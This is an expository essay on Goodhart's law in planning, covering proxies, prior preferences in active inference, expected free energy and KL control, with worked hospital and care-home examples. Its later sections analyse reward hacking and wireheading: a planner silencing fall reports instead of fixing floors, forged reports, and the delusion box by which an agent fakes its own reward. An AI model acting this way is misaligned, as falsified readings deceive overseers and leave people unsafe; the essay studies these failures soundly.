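# Goodhart's Law in Expected-Utility Planning: Proxies, Prior Preferences, KL Control and Risk Sensitivity

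## Planning by expected utility, and what a proxy is

Expected-utility planning is a method of choosing under uncertainty. The planner, which may be a person, a public body or a computer program, predicts the possible results of each available course of action, scores them by how good they are, and takes the course with the highest average score. Planners can seldom score exactly what they want, so they use a proxy, which is a measure that has correlated with it in the past. According to Goodhart's law, this correlation tends to break down once planners use the proxy to choose what to do.

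A plan is a course of action, or a rule for choosing actions as events unfold (much of the technical literature says "policy"). An outcome is whatever the planner's preferences are about. A forecast assigns each outcome a probability under each plan, and a utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of a plan is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

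EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × utility(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums up expected utility theory with the slogan "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

Suppose a hospital has to decide whether to send patients home three or five days after an operation. Each patient then either recovers at home or has to return. In this made-up example, staff expect 5% to return after a five-day stay and 20% after a three-day stay. A recovery is worth 10 after a five-day stay and 11 after a three-day stay, since people like to be home. A return is worth 2 after a five-day stay and 1 after a three-day stay.

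- Five days: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6
- Three days: 0.80 × 11 + 0.20 × 1 = 9.0

The five-day plan wins, even though the best single outcome is only possible under the other one.

The rule does not fix the utilities. Decision theorists have proved representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms (for instance, whoever prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c) chooses as if maximising expected utility for some utility function. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this gives very little guidance, because the axioms don't restrict what the function favours. A perfectly consistent planner can pursue something terrible, so whoever sets a planner to work still has to supply the goal.

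### True utility, proxy and error

V is the true utility of an outcome, meaning how good it is by the intended goal. U is the proxy, the number that the planner actually maximises. The error is X = U − V. Utilities have no natural unit or zero, since multiplying V by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change how it ranks plans. The subtraction therefore requires fixing a scale for V and expressing U on the same scale.

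Now suppose the hospital's managers have figures for length of stay but not for patients' health. They award 9 points for a three-day stay and 6 for a five-day stay, whatever happens to the patient afterwards.

| Outcome | V | U | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers after five days | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Returns after five days | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Recovers after three days | 11 | 9 | −2 |
| Returns after three days | 1 | 9 | +8 |

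The three-day plan scores 9 on the proxy and the five-day plan scores 6, so the managers choose the three-day plan, which is worse. Since U = V + X for every outcome, each plan's average U is its average V plus its average X. The three-day plan's 3-point lead in U is therefore a deficit of 0.6 in V plus an advantage of 3.6 in X. Error can mislead a planner only if it differs between plans, because an error that was the same for every outcome would cancel out of the comparison. Here the average error of the three-day plan is zero, so the managers value that plan correctly and choose it because they underrate the five-day plan.

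### Why planners use proxies

The most common reason for using a proxy is that the goal is hard to measure. Neth's examples are step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. A proxy may leave out some of the features that matter. It may include them all but weight them wrongly, as when someone adds x and y together without knowing how much each matters. Or it may track a different feature that the planner believes is correlated with the goal, as length of stay does.

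A goal can also be impossible to write down, even for someone who would recognise success on seeing it. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), contrast chess with nearly everything else. One can state the whole goal of chess by assigning 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position. In a richer setting, there may be infinitely many possible situations, and nobody has the time to say what each is worth, let alone how to trade one good against another.

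People who cannot write a goal down sometimes try to have a program learn it from examples, and the proxy is then limited by the data. Van Roy describes a method for training AI systems that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. A person repeatedly compares two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. A program then searches for a reward function (reward is utility that accrues step by step) that makes those choices probable, on the assumption that the person picks the first stretch with probability σ(R₁ − R₂). Here R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards in the two stretches, and σ is the logistic function. If the first stretch's total is 2 points higher, the person has an 88% chance of picking it.

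One experiment used the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there. Van Roy attributes this to people choosing between clips based on what they expect to happen next, as well as what is already good. People prefer a clip in which the player heads towards the key, so the fitted reward function assigns high reward to climbing the ladder itself. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the assumed link between choices and rewards was wrong.

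Different reasons for using a proxy leave different remedies open. A hospital that finds health expensive to measure can still pay for an occasional survey. People who cannot write down their goal can often judge a particular case. Users of a learned proxy can check where its training data came from and trust it less in cases unlike that data.

### Goodhart's law

The law began in monetary policy, as something of a joke. In 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and his colleagues found a fairly stable relation in British data between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this finding as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending, reasoning that if the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could control it through interest rates alone.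 It dropped the limits in 1971. Banks, now free to compete, offered much better rates on deposits, and in 1972 and 1973 broad money (a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than the relation implied, so the relation had broken down within a couple of years of its discovery.

Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the change of regime itself, whereas critics blamed lax policy. The corresponding relation for narrow money, which the Bank had not made its main measure, held up. In other developed countries, the relation that failed most clearly was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen to watch. This evidence is suggestive but falls well short of proof, since those years were turbulent for every economy. Goodhart drew on it for what he called a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975.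 The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper the following year, identifies it as the first reference to Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, in which an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. By 1997 Goodhart remembered the line without the words "tend to", which makes the claim much stronger.

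The best-known version of Goodhart's law came from writers on accountability. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took this up in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, and gave it the wording that has lasted: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, notes that she was writing about examination results and extends the point to the metrics academics use to judge one another.

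Manheim and Garrabrant, who sort Goodhart failures into four kinds by mechanism, offer a definition that is more precise than Strathern's sentence and better suited to planning. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the intended goal and its proxy to collapse. The relationship must have existed beforehand, which distinguishes the law from a plain mistake about the goal. A hospital that judged its surgeons by car park revenue would be making a plain mistake, because that revenue never had anything to do with patients' health. A short stay, by contrast, indicates a quick recovery as long as doctors send patients home when they are well. It no longer indicates one once managers set the discharge date in order to score well.

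Data from before anyone optimised can distinguish a badly chosen measure from a Goodhart effect. If U and V already failed to rise together, the measure was wrong from the start. If they rose together until optimisation began, it is a Goodhart effect, which is worse because the earlier data show no problem. The distinction is not always sharp. Van Roy describes King Midas as a case of misspecified reward, which is correct, but it was also a Goodhart effect if more gold had meant a better life at every quantity the king had ever had. Neth prefers to study "proxy failure", which covers any case in which maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse, even if they get worse from the first step. That category is useful for deciding whether to optimise at all, but the narrower category of Goodhart effects is more useful for asking what *selection* does to a proxy.

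### Searching where nobody has looked

Every proxy has some error, but planners get special attention because they search. A doctor who glances at lengths of stay to see how a ward is doing usually sees the kind of outcomes on which people checked the measure, because ordinary practice produces them. A planner compares all the outcomes it could bring about and chooses the one with the highest score. The highest scores tend to lie outside the recorded data, and Manheim and Garrabrant warn that worlds in which a proxy takes an extreme value may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed its relation to the goal.

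Suppose true utility depends on a measurable quantity m as V = m − 0.01m², and m was between 0 and 5 in every past case. Over that range, the proxy U = m is never wrong by more than 0.25, so no reasonable audit of the records would reject it. A planner that maximises U does well if it can raise m only to 10, where V = 9. If it can raise m to 100, V falls to 0, and at 150 V is −75. The data and the proxy are the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because of how far the planner can raise m. Maximising a proxy is therefore not always harmful. Neth grants that it often improves matters for a while, and worries most about AI systems, because training applies a lot of optimisation pressure and deployment may be on a planetary scale.

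If the trouble lies in leaving familiar ground, it would help to have a number for how far a plan has gone. The starting point for such a number is a reference distribution, p: the probabilities of the various outcomes, or of the various actions, in the absence of optimisation. At the hospital, p might describe ordinary practice, under which 10% of patients leave by day three and 90% later. A plan brings about some other distribution, q. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is the average under q of the logarithm of q/p:

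KL(q‖p) = Σ q(o) ln [q(o)/p(o)]

A plan that sends half the patients home by day three has a divergence from ordinary practice of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.51 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. A plan that sends everyone home by day three has a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. The divergence is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if q gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under p. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because the order of q and p matters. Swapping them in the first calculation gives 0.37 nats.

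KL divergence also doesn't depend on how good the outcomes are. If a disease kills half of those who catch it under the reference, a plan that saves everybody and a plan that kills everybody are both 0.69 nats from the reference.

Log-evidence is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to what one observes. A model that gave 90% probability to the event that occurred has a log-evidence of ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11, compared with −2.30 if it had given 10%. Statisticians use log-evidence to compare models, and higher is better. In planning, the model can be a prior preference, a distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes one wants. High log-evidence then means getting what one wants.

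The rule of maximising expected U contains no safeguard against a proxy that fails outside a certain range. There are three well-developed ways of altering the rule. A planner can represent its goal as a probability distribution over outcomes instead of a list of utilities. It can subtract a penalty for every nat by which its plan diverges from a reference distribution. Or it can consider the spread of outcomes as well as their average, which makes it more cautious or more risk-seeking. People developed much of the mathematical theory behind these methods for reasons that have little to do with Goodhart's law. Do any of them change what happens when U and V no longer agree?

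## Writing preferences as probabilities

Replacing a list of utilities with a prior preference distribution makes planning look like statistics, because the best plan is the one whose results are most probable under a model of a good world. A planner that only maximises expected log-evidence under this distribution is still maximising expected utility, so any error in the proxy carries over in full. The planner may choose a different plan if it tries to match the distribution or values information for its own sake.

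### From utilities to probabilities and back

To turn a utility u into a prior preference, take the exponential of each outcome's utility and divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

P̃(o) = exp(u(o)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(u(o))

The logarithm of this is ln P̃(o) = u(o) − ln Z. Z is the same number whatever the planner does, so averaging over the forecast for a plan gives

Σ P(o | plan) ln P̃(o) = EU(plan) − ln Z

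The left-hand side is the expected log-evidence under the prior preference, also called the expected log-preference. It differs from expected utility by a constant, so the two rank all plans identically. To go back, set u(o) = ln P̃(o) and add any constant. (The logarithm has to come before the averaging. A planner that averages the probabilities first becomes optimistic about risky plans.)

In the hospital example, the true utility V and the length-of-stay proxy U each yield a prior preference.

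| Outcome | V | Preference from V | U | Preference from U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers after five days | 10 | 0.269 | 6 | 0.024 |
| Returns after five days | 2 | 0.0001 | 6 | 0.024 |
| Recovers after three days | 11 | 0.731 | 9 | 0.476 |
| Returns after three days | 1 | 0.00003 | 9 | 0.476 |

Under the preference from V, the five-day plan has an expected log-preference of −1.71 and the three-day plan −2.31, a gap of 0.6 in favour of five days. Under the preference from U, the scores are −3.74 and −0.74, a gap of 3 in favour of three days. These gaps are the same as under the original utilities. In general, the logarithm of the ratio between the two preferences is the proxy error X plus a constant. The preference from U is a proper distribution, but it gives nearly half its probability to patients who go home early and have to come back.

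The scale of the utilities, which was arbitrary before, now determines how sharply P̃ peaks, because doubling every utility squares the ratio between any two preferences. The total Z must also be finite. The proxy U = m, which tracked true utility well for small m but very badly for large m, therefore has no prior preference if m can grow without limit. If m cannot exceed 150, the distribution exists, and 63% of its probability lies between 149 and 150, where true utility is below −73.

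Prior preferences are used mainly in active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience, associated with Karl Friston, in which an agent perceives and acts by the same kind of statistical inference. Papers in this field have often written P(o) both for what the agent prefers and for what its model of the world predicts, so readers have to check which is meant. Champion, Bowman and colleagues insist on separating the two in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, and call the first a target distribution. High log-evidence under the world model means only that events did not surprise the agent, whether or not it wanted them.

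### Maximising a preference and matching it

A distribution invites a use that a list of utilities does not. The planner can try to make outcomes occur in the proportions that P̃ gives. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, distinguish "evidence objectives", which maximise expected log-preference, from "divergence objectives", which minimise the KL divergence of predicted from preferred outcomes. If q is the distribution of outcomes under a plan, the two are related by

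KL(q‖P̃) = −Σ q(o) ln P̃(o) − H(q)

where H(q) = −Σ q(o) ln q(o) is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are. A matcher therefore wants what the maximiser wants plus as much spread as possible.

Suppose two outcomes have P̃ = (0.9, 0.1). A plan that always yields the first has an expected log-preference of ln 0.9 = −0.105. A plan that yields the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time scores 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) = −0.325, so the maximiser chooses the first plan. The KL divergence from P̃ is 0.105 for the first plan and 0 for the second, so the matcher chooses the second plan, even though it yields the less preferred outcome 10% of the time.

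Millidge and colleagues illustrated the same thing with a two-humped preference, the sum of two bell curves centred on 1 and 4. A planner that maximised put nearly all its predicted outcomes in a very thin spike at the highest point, while one that matched the preference reproduced both humps almost exactly.

They also suggest that matching explains an old puzzle from psychology. People who choose repeatedly between an option that pays 90% of the time and one that pays 10% often pick the worse one about a tenth of the time, although they would earn more by always picking the better one. The explanation works if people have a 90/10 preference over *which option they pick*. If they had a 90/10 preference over winning and losing, always picking the better option would match it perfectly, and the puzzle would remain. So the suggestion depends on an assumption about what the preferences are over,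 which we can't check from the behaviour alone.

The difference between the maximiser and the matcher shrinks as P̃ sharpens. Doubling the utilities behind P̃ = (0.9, 0.1) cuts the matcher's share of second outcomes from 10% to 1.2%, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.015%. The maximiser's choice stays the same. The gap closes because the utility term grows with every doubling, while the entropy of N outcomes cannot exceed ln N. Millidge and colleagues point out that the two objectives agree in the limit of a single peak.

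To see whether matching protects a planner whose proxy is wrong, suppose the hospital can choose what share of patients to send home on day three. A matcher picks the share for which the distribution over the four outcomes diverges least from P̃.

| Planner | Sent home on day three | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser, using V | 0% | 9.60 |
| Matcher, using V | 43% | 9.34 |
| Matcher, using U divided by 10 | 65% | 9.21 |
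| Matcher, using U | 96% | 9.02 |
| Maximiser, using U | 100% | 9.00 |

With the wrong utilities, matching recovers 0.02 of the 0.60 lost by using the proxy. Softening the preference by a factor of ten recovers about a third of the loss, because the wrong utilities then have less influence on the matcher's choices. The same softness leads to worse decisions when the preference is right, and the matcher that uses V sends 43% of patients home too early. Its objective even treats the higher rate of returns after three days as a small advantage, worth 0.30 nats, because it makes outcomes more varied. Matching limits how far a planner goes in any direction, whether good or bad.

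### Expected free energy

Most planners don't observe what they care about directly. A hidden state s, such as an infection, causes a reading o, such as a test result. In active inference, preferences are commonly over readings, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy. For a given plan, let q(s) be the forecast of the hidden state, P(o|s) the probability of each reading given the state, q(o) the resulting forecast of readings, and q(s|o) what the planner would believe about the state after seeing reading o. Then

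G = −Σ q(o) ln P̃(o) − Σ q(o) KL(q(s|o)‖q(s))

The first sum is the expected log-preference. The second is the expected information gain, or how much the reading will change the planner's beliefs on average. Both have a minus sign, so a planner that minimises G seeks preferred readings and informative ones.

The other form follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives q(s|o)/q(s) = P(o|s)/q(o). Taking logarithms and averaging over states and readings turns the information gain into H(q(o)) − A, where A is the ambiguity, the expected entropy of readings given the hidden state. An informative test is thus one with varied results, little of whose variation is noise. Substituting this into G gives

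G = −Σ q(o) ln P̃(o) − H(q(o)) + A = KL(q(o)‖P̃(o)) + A

So expected free energy equals outcome divergence plus ambiguity. (Active inference calls the outcome divergence "risk", which has nothing to do with risk aversion.)

Suppose a ward has two ways of treating an infection. Plan A cures every patient but requires a test that gives the wrong result 10% of the time. Plan B cures 80% of patients and comes with a test that is never wrong. The ward prefers negative results, with P̃(negative) = 0.9 and P̃(positive) = 0.1.

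| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a negative result | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Minus expected log-preference | 0.325 | 0.545 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.500 |
| Outcome divergence | 0 | 0.044 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.325 | 0.044 |

Both forms give the same total and favor Plan B, although it leaves a fifth of the patients infected. Under Plan A the ward already knows that everyone is well, so the test provides no information, and its noise counts against the plan. The formula gives credit for information even if it has no later use. A sharper preference, with P̃ = 0.999 for a negative result, reverses the choice, giving an expected free energy of 0.692 for Plan A and 0.882 for Plan B. How many patients the ward will trade for a better test therefore depends on the scale of its preferences, which was arbitrary when they were utilities. Because the preferences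 are over test readings, tampering with the test would also improve the score.

Dropping terms from G gives simpler planning rules. Without the information gain in the first form, minimising G is maximising expected utility, and the ward takes Plan A. Without the ambiguity in the second form, only the outcome divergence remains, and minimising it is KL control. Millidge and colleagues class KL control as a matching objective, and wrote in 2021 that researchers had applied it only where the planner could see the state directly. Ambiguity is zero in that setting, so the information gain equals the entropy of the outcomes, which matching already rewards. For N possible outcomes, this entropy is ln N minus the divergence from a uniform distribution. The planner is therefore maximising utility minus a KL penalty, with the uniform distribution as its reference, though KL control in general allows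 any reference. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) note in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that a planner with no preferences is left with Bayesian experimental design, choosing actions only for what they will reveal.

### One goal, four preferences

Even when the goal is agreed, someone has to choose a probability distribution to express it. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested how much this choice matters. Their agents started in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. They could see which tile they were on but had to learn what each action did. Each episode had five steps, which left four moves, and the agent compared all 256 possible sequences of moves. Six of these reach the goal.

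The agents' preferences differed in two ways. A hard preference put nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft preference spread it over the tiles according to their distance from the target. Some agents had the final goal as their target at every step, while others had a different target tile for each step, along a route to the corner. The experimenters trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

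Agents with hard preferences and intermediate goals did best: from episode 8 onwards, all ten reached the corner every time. Agents with soft preferences and intermediate goals took longer to learn, and some still failed in several episodes after the main learning phase ended at episode 17. Agents with only the final goal learned more slowly still. Their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 but recovered quickly, and in most episodes after that at least 60% of them reached the corner. Torresan and colleagues report that the soft-preference agents in this group reached the goal 15% of the time and the hard-preference agents 14.2%, which is a small difference with ten agents of each kind. These figures are presumably shares of all time steps, in which case the maximum is 20%, because an agent can be on the goal tile only at the last of its five steps.

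Agents with intermediate goals settled on a single route, while agents with only the final goal discovered all six and ended up with a more accurate picture of what their actions did. Torresan and colleagues think this might make the agents with only the final goal more robust if a route were blocked, though they did not test this.

Agents with only the final goal rated some plans that they had hardly tried, and that led nowhere near the goal, above plans that worked. An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose P̃ is 0.92 for the goal tile and 0.01 for each of the other eight, and a plan's total score is the sum of its scores over the four moves.

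| Plan | Outcome divergence | Minus expected log-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Known to reach the goal on the fourth move | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Hardly tried, could end up on any tile | 7.6 | 16.4 |
| Known to miss the goal throughout | 18.4 | 18.4 |

A successful plan spends three moves on tiles that are certainly wrong, and each of these moves adds 4.6 nats to the KL divergence from the preferred distribution. A flat forecast adds only 1.9 nats per move, because a flat distribution is closer to the preferred peak than a distribution peaked in the wrong place. A matcher therefore chooses the plan with the flat forecast. A maximiser of expected log-preference would choose the successful plan, and its objective differs from the matcher's only by an entropy term, so that term causes the mistake.

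The agents still often succeeded, for a reason unrelated to their preferences. Instead of carrying out the top-rated plan, they added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with each action and took the action with the highest total. The six good plans together usually outweighed the bad ones. An agent that tried an unfamiliar plan also learned where it led, and the plan's rating then fell. Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore. But it means a planner of this kind can favour a plan *because* its consequences are unknown, which is a drawback if proxies fail in unfamiliar situations.

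The final goal was correct in all four conditions, so the experiment does not show what happens when it is wrong. The intermediate goals were proxies for the final one, and they worked because the experimenters knew a correct route and made each goal apply at only one step. Without that time limit, an agent might have stopped at an intermediate tile, as the *Montezuma's Revenge* agent stalled at the top of its ladder.

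### Is a log-preference just a reward?

Researchers disagree about whether prior preferences differ substantively from the rewards of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) argue in *Active inference* that they do. In active inference, reward is one more observation, which the agent may or may not prefer. What counts as good therefore depends on the agent and can change, whereas a reward function is normally part of the environment. An agent with no preferences can also still act sensibly, because it values information. When they removed the reward from simulations of FrozenLake, a small grid-world game, the active inference agent kept exploring to improve its model. An agent using Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from the rewards it collects, did not. A third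 agent, which used Bayesian reinforcement learning, behaved much like the active inference agent, so information-seeking is not unique to active inference.

Sajid and colleagues go further and claim that active inference "bypasses" the problem of badly specified rewards, because prior beliefs about preferred outcomes replace the reward function. They acknowledge that the distinction is in one sense false, since one can read a reward function as a log-preference and vice versa. But they argue that a maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an agent that matches a distribution divides its time among states in proportion to their probabilities. This is a real difference between maximising and matching, but they note that some reinforcement learning algorithms also match distributions.

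Torresan and colleagues disagree, arguing that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". Hard preferences correspond to sparse rewards, soft preferences to dense rewards, and intermediate goals to reward shaping in reinforcement learning. In larger applications, researchers commonly give the active inference agent the reward from a standard test environment as an observation and specify a preference for high values. Torresan and colleagues also cite a 2023 proof by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues that one recursive way of minimising expected free energy maximises reward in problems with a fixed horizon.

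Torresan and colleagues are right on the point that matters for proxies. A designer can make every mistake in writing down P̃ that they could make in writing down U, because the algebra converts each one. The best counterargument is that an agent might learn its preferences, so nobody has to write them down. In the scheme Sajid and colleagues describe, the agent learns which outcomes it can bring about and comes to prefer them. This removes the badly written reward function, but it also removes the only link between the agent and anybody's intentions, since an outcome can be easy to achieve and still be terrible. Sajid and colleagues concede that such an agent may settle into a niche that, in reinforcement learning terms, minimises reward.

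### Where expected free energy comes from

If expected free energy followed from first principles, any rational planner might have reason to include its extra terms, and Plan B in the infection example would be harder to dismiss. The usual argument that it does starts from variational free energy, which is never less than minus the log-evidence. An agent that minimises variational free energy arrives at good beliefs about hidden states. According to Friston's free energy principle, living systems behave as if they were minimising it. On this argument, such an agent must expect to keep minimising it, and will therefore choose the plan with the lowest *expected* free energy.

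Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that extending free energy into the future does not give expected free energy. They keep the original formula, apply it to future readings and average over the forecast. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, is still an upper bound on minus the expected log-preference. But its information term has the opposite sign to the one in expected free energy, so an agent that minimised it would pursue its goal while learning as little as possible. Expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain. They conclude that the drive to explore is "present by construction" and does not come from variational inference.

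Their proposed replacement is the divergence between predicted and desired futures, taken over readings and hidden states together. It has the same information term as expected free energy, but it also rewards noisy readings by exactly the amount that the ambiguity term penalises them. If the planner's beliefs about hidden states are exact, the replacement therefore reduces to the outcome divergence alone. It would choose Plan A, which has a divergence of 0, compared with 0.044 for the other plan. Two objectives with the same information term can therefore favour different plans, one of which leaves a fifth of the patients ill.

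Champion and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by trying to derive all the published versions of expected free energy from a single definition. The version with preferences over readings yields all the others, though it yields those with preferences over hidden states only as upper bounds. However, Champion and colleagues found no rigorous justification in the literature for the version with preferences over readings. The version with preferences over hidden states has a justification that starts by assuming the agent will reach its preferred states. But because that version is only an upper bound on the first, justifying it does not justify the first.

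It also isn't always possible to translate between the versions. Champion and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reports which of two states holds and is right 60% of the time. Someone who wants the first reading 80% of the time would need to prefer the first state with probability 2 and the second with probability −1. No mixture of states produces the first reading more than 60% of the time, so no preference over states matches this preference over readings.

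Friston and colleagues have offered a foundation from physics, also discussed by Champion and colleagues, for systems in which random fluctuations are negligible. In these systems the different versions coincide and expected free energy does connect to variational free energy, but the ambiguity is close to zero. Friston and colleagues keep the ambiguity term in applications so that agents seek unambiguous situations, which is a reasonable design choice but does not follow from the derivation.

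In the most recent attempt, de Vries and colleagues do obtain expected free energy by minimising an ordinary variational free energy. They multiply the agent's model of the world by a preference over hidden states and by three further factors that they call epistemic priors. One favours plans that keep many future states open, one favours states that give clear readings, and one favours readings from which the agent can learn about the parameters of its model. With these factors, the variational free energy splits into the average expected free energy of the plans and a penalty for changing beliefs. The best distribution over plans then gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−P − G − B), where P is the plan's penalty under the agent's prior habits, G its expected free energy and B the penalty for changing beliefs.

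The theorem is useful in practice because planners can use standard inference software and stop the computation at any point with a usable answer. It is weaker as an answer to Millidge and colleagues. The epistemic priors are exponentials of exactly the entropies and divergences needed to obtain expected free energy, and they depend on beliefs the agent is still inferring. Somebody who didn't already want an information-seeking agent would have no reason to choose them. De Vries and colleagues have shown that expected free energy can be written as variational inference, but not that planners ought to use it. On present evidence, the case for using it rests on how well it works.

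### What the information is good for

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) proves bounds on the regret of active inference, which is the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knows its environment and acts optimally. The paper compares active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, which adds an exploration term to each action's estimated value to allow for how far the estimate may be too low. In the versions that always take the highest-scoring action, the two agents differ only in this term.

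Information gain is a poor guide to exploration when the reward function is fixed. After N tries of an action, the error in its estimated value shrinks roughly as 1/√N, but the information gained from another try shrinks as 1/N. After 100 tries, the error is about 0.1 and the information gain about 0.01, up to constants. The agent's incentive to explore therefore runs out while its estimates can still be badly wrong, and in some environments it has a lasting chance of abandoning the best action. Its losses then grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Taking the square root of the information gain and rescaling it fixes this, but the agent's guarantee is still no better than that of Bayes-UCBVI.

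Using information gain works better when goals keep changing in response to what the agent has seen. If an adversary picks each new goal after inspecting the agent's data, Bayes-UCBVI's losses can grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes, because its allowances are accurate only for goals fixed beforehand. Information gain about how the world works does not depend on the goal, and the repaired agent's losses grow only with the square root of time. An agent that sets its own goals from experience is in a similar position.

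Kandemir and Çelikok also prove a result that resembles the choice between Plan A and Plan B. When an agent has to learn which states to treat as equivalent, information gain can lead it to prefer a worse action just because that action produces many distinct observations. Part of the difficulty is that active inference adds nats of information to reward at an exchange rate that the core theory doesn't specify.

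All these results measure losses against the stated reward. In the standard formulation, as Kandemir and Çelikok describe it, P̃ is a fixed distribution that the agent conditions on but does not update. Information gain improves the agent's knowledge of the world but does not change its preferences. Even with perfect forecasts of how many patients would return, the hospital managers' three-day plan would still have scored highest on the proxy.

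## Preferring a reading versus preferring the state behind it

Most planners learn about the world through an instrument or a report, and a planner whose preferences are over the report can satisfy them either by improving the world or by falsifying the report. A planner that forecasts better is more likely to notice that falsification would work. Defining the preferences over the hidden state that the report describes removes the incentive to falsify it, but only if the planner's beliefs about that state are accurate.

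### A care home that wants few reported falls

Suppose a care home tracks falls through monthly staff reports. The hidden state is whether the home is safe, and the reading is the number of falls reported, either "few" or "many". The planner has a preference over the reading, with P̃(few) = 0.9 and P̃(many) = 0.1, and it can choose between two plans. Repairing the floors makes the home safe with probability 0.8, and staff continue to report accurately. Punishing anyone who files a report leaves the home safe with probability 0.3, and the reading is always "few".

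| | Repair the floors | Silence the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the home is safe | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Probability that reports say "few" | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Expected log-preference | −0.545 | −0.105 |
| Information gain | 0.500 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.044 | 0.105 |

A planner that maximises expected utility silences the reports. It correctly predicts that a home with silenced reports will probably be unsafe, but its preferences don't include safety.

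A planner that minimises expected free energy repairs the floors, because it learns about the home from accurate reports and learns nothing from silenced ones. But if the preference for few reports is strong enough, the planner will falsify them anyway. If P̃(few) = p, silence has an advantage of 0.2 × ln(p/(1 − p)) in expected log-preference, while repair has an advantage of 0.500 in information gain. The two are equal when p is about 0.924. At p = 0.99 the advantage of silence is 0.92, which exceeds 0.500, so the planner silences the reports. Doubling the utilities behind P̃(few) = 0.9 raises it to 0.988, which is enough to switch the choice from repair to silence.

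The ambiguity term penalises noisy sensors, so it does not penalise silencing the report. A silenced report reads "few" whether or not the home is safe, so its entropy given the hidden state is zero, the same as for a perfect sensor. The term can even encourage tampering. Suppose that after the repairs staff remain honest but get the report wrong one month in ten. The ambiguity of the repair plan rises to 0.325 and its expected free energy to 0.429, and the planner chooses silencing instead. The two plans break even at an error rate of only about 1%.

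Information gain can also reward forged reports if they are informative about any hidden state, even one unrelated to safety. A clerk could throw the real reports away and write "many" in any month when the winning number in the home's raffle ends in 0, and "few" in every other month. The reports would then be "few" 90% of the time, which matches the preference exactly, so the outcome divergence is zero. The ambiguity is also zero, because the winning number is a hidden state that fully determines the report. The expected free energy is therefore 0, the lowest possible, although the floors are unchanged. Counting only information about safety would raise the expected free energy to 0.325. But the designer would then have to specify which hidden states matter, and a designer who can do that could have written the preference over those states in the first place.

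### The delusion box

Researchers call this sort of tampering wireheading, after rats in a 1954 experiment that neglected food to stimulate electrodes in their own brains. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies it with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which sits between an agent and its environment. One part of each action affects the environment as usual, and the other part is a program that the box runs on whatever the environment sends back. The agent sees only the program's output.

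They considered four kinds of agent, all of which learn about their environment and plan ahead. The first maximises a reward that arrives as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects from doing the real task. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), since the agent might earn 1 anyway in a world without the box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that earns 0.5 from the real task will use the box when it is 67% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 will use it when it is 91% sure. Doing well at the real task only delays the switch, because the agent can keep exploring until it is sure enough.

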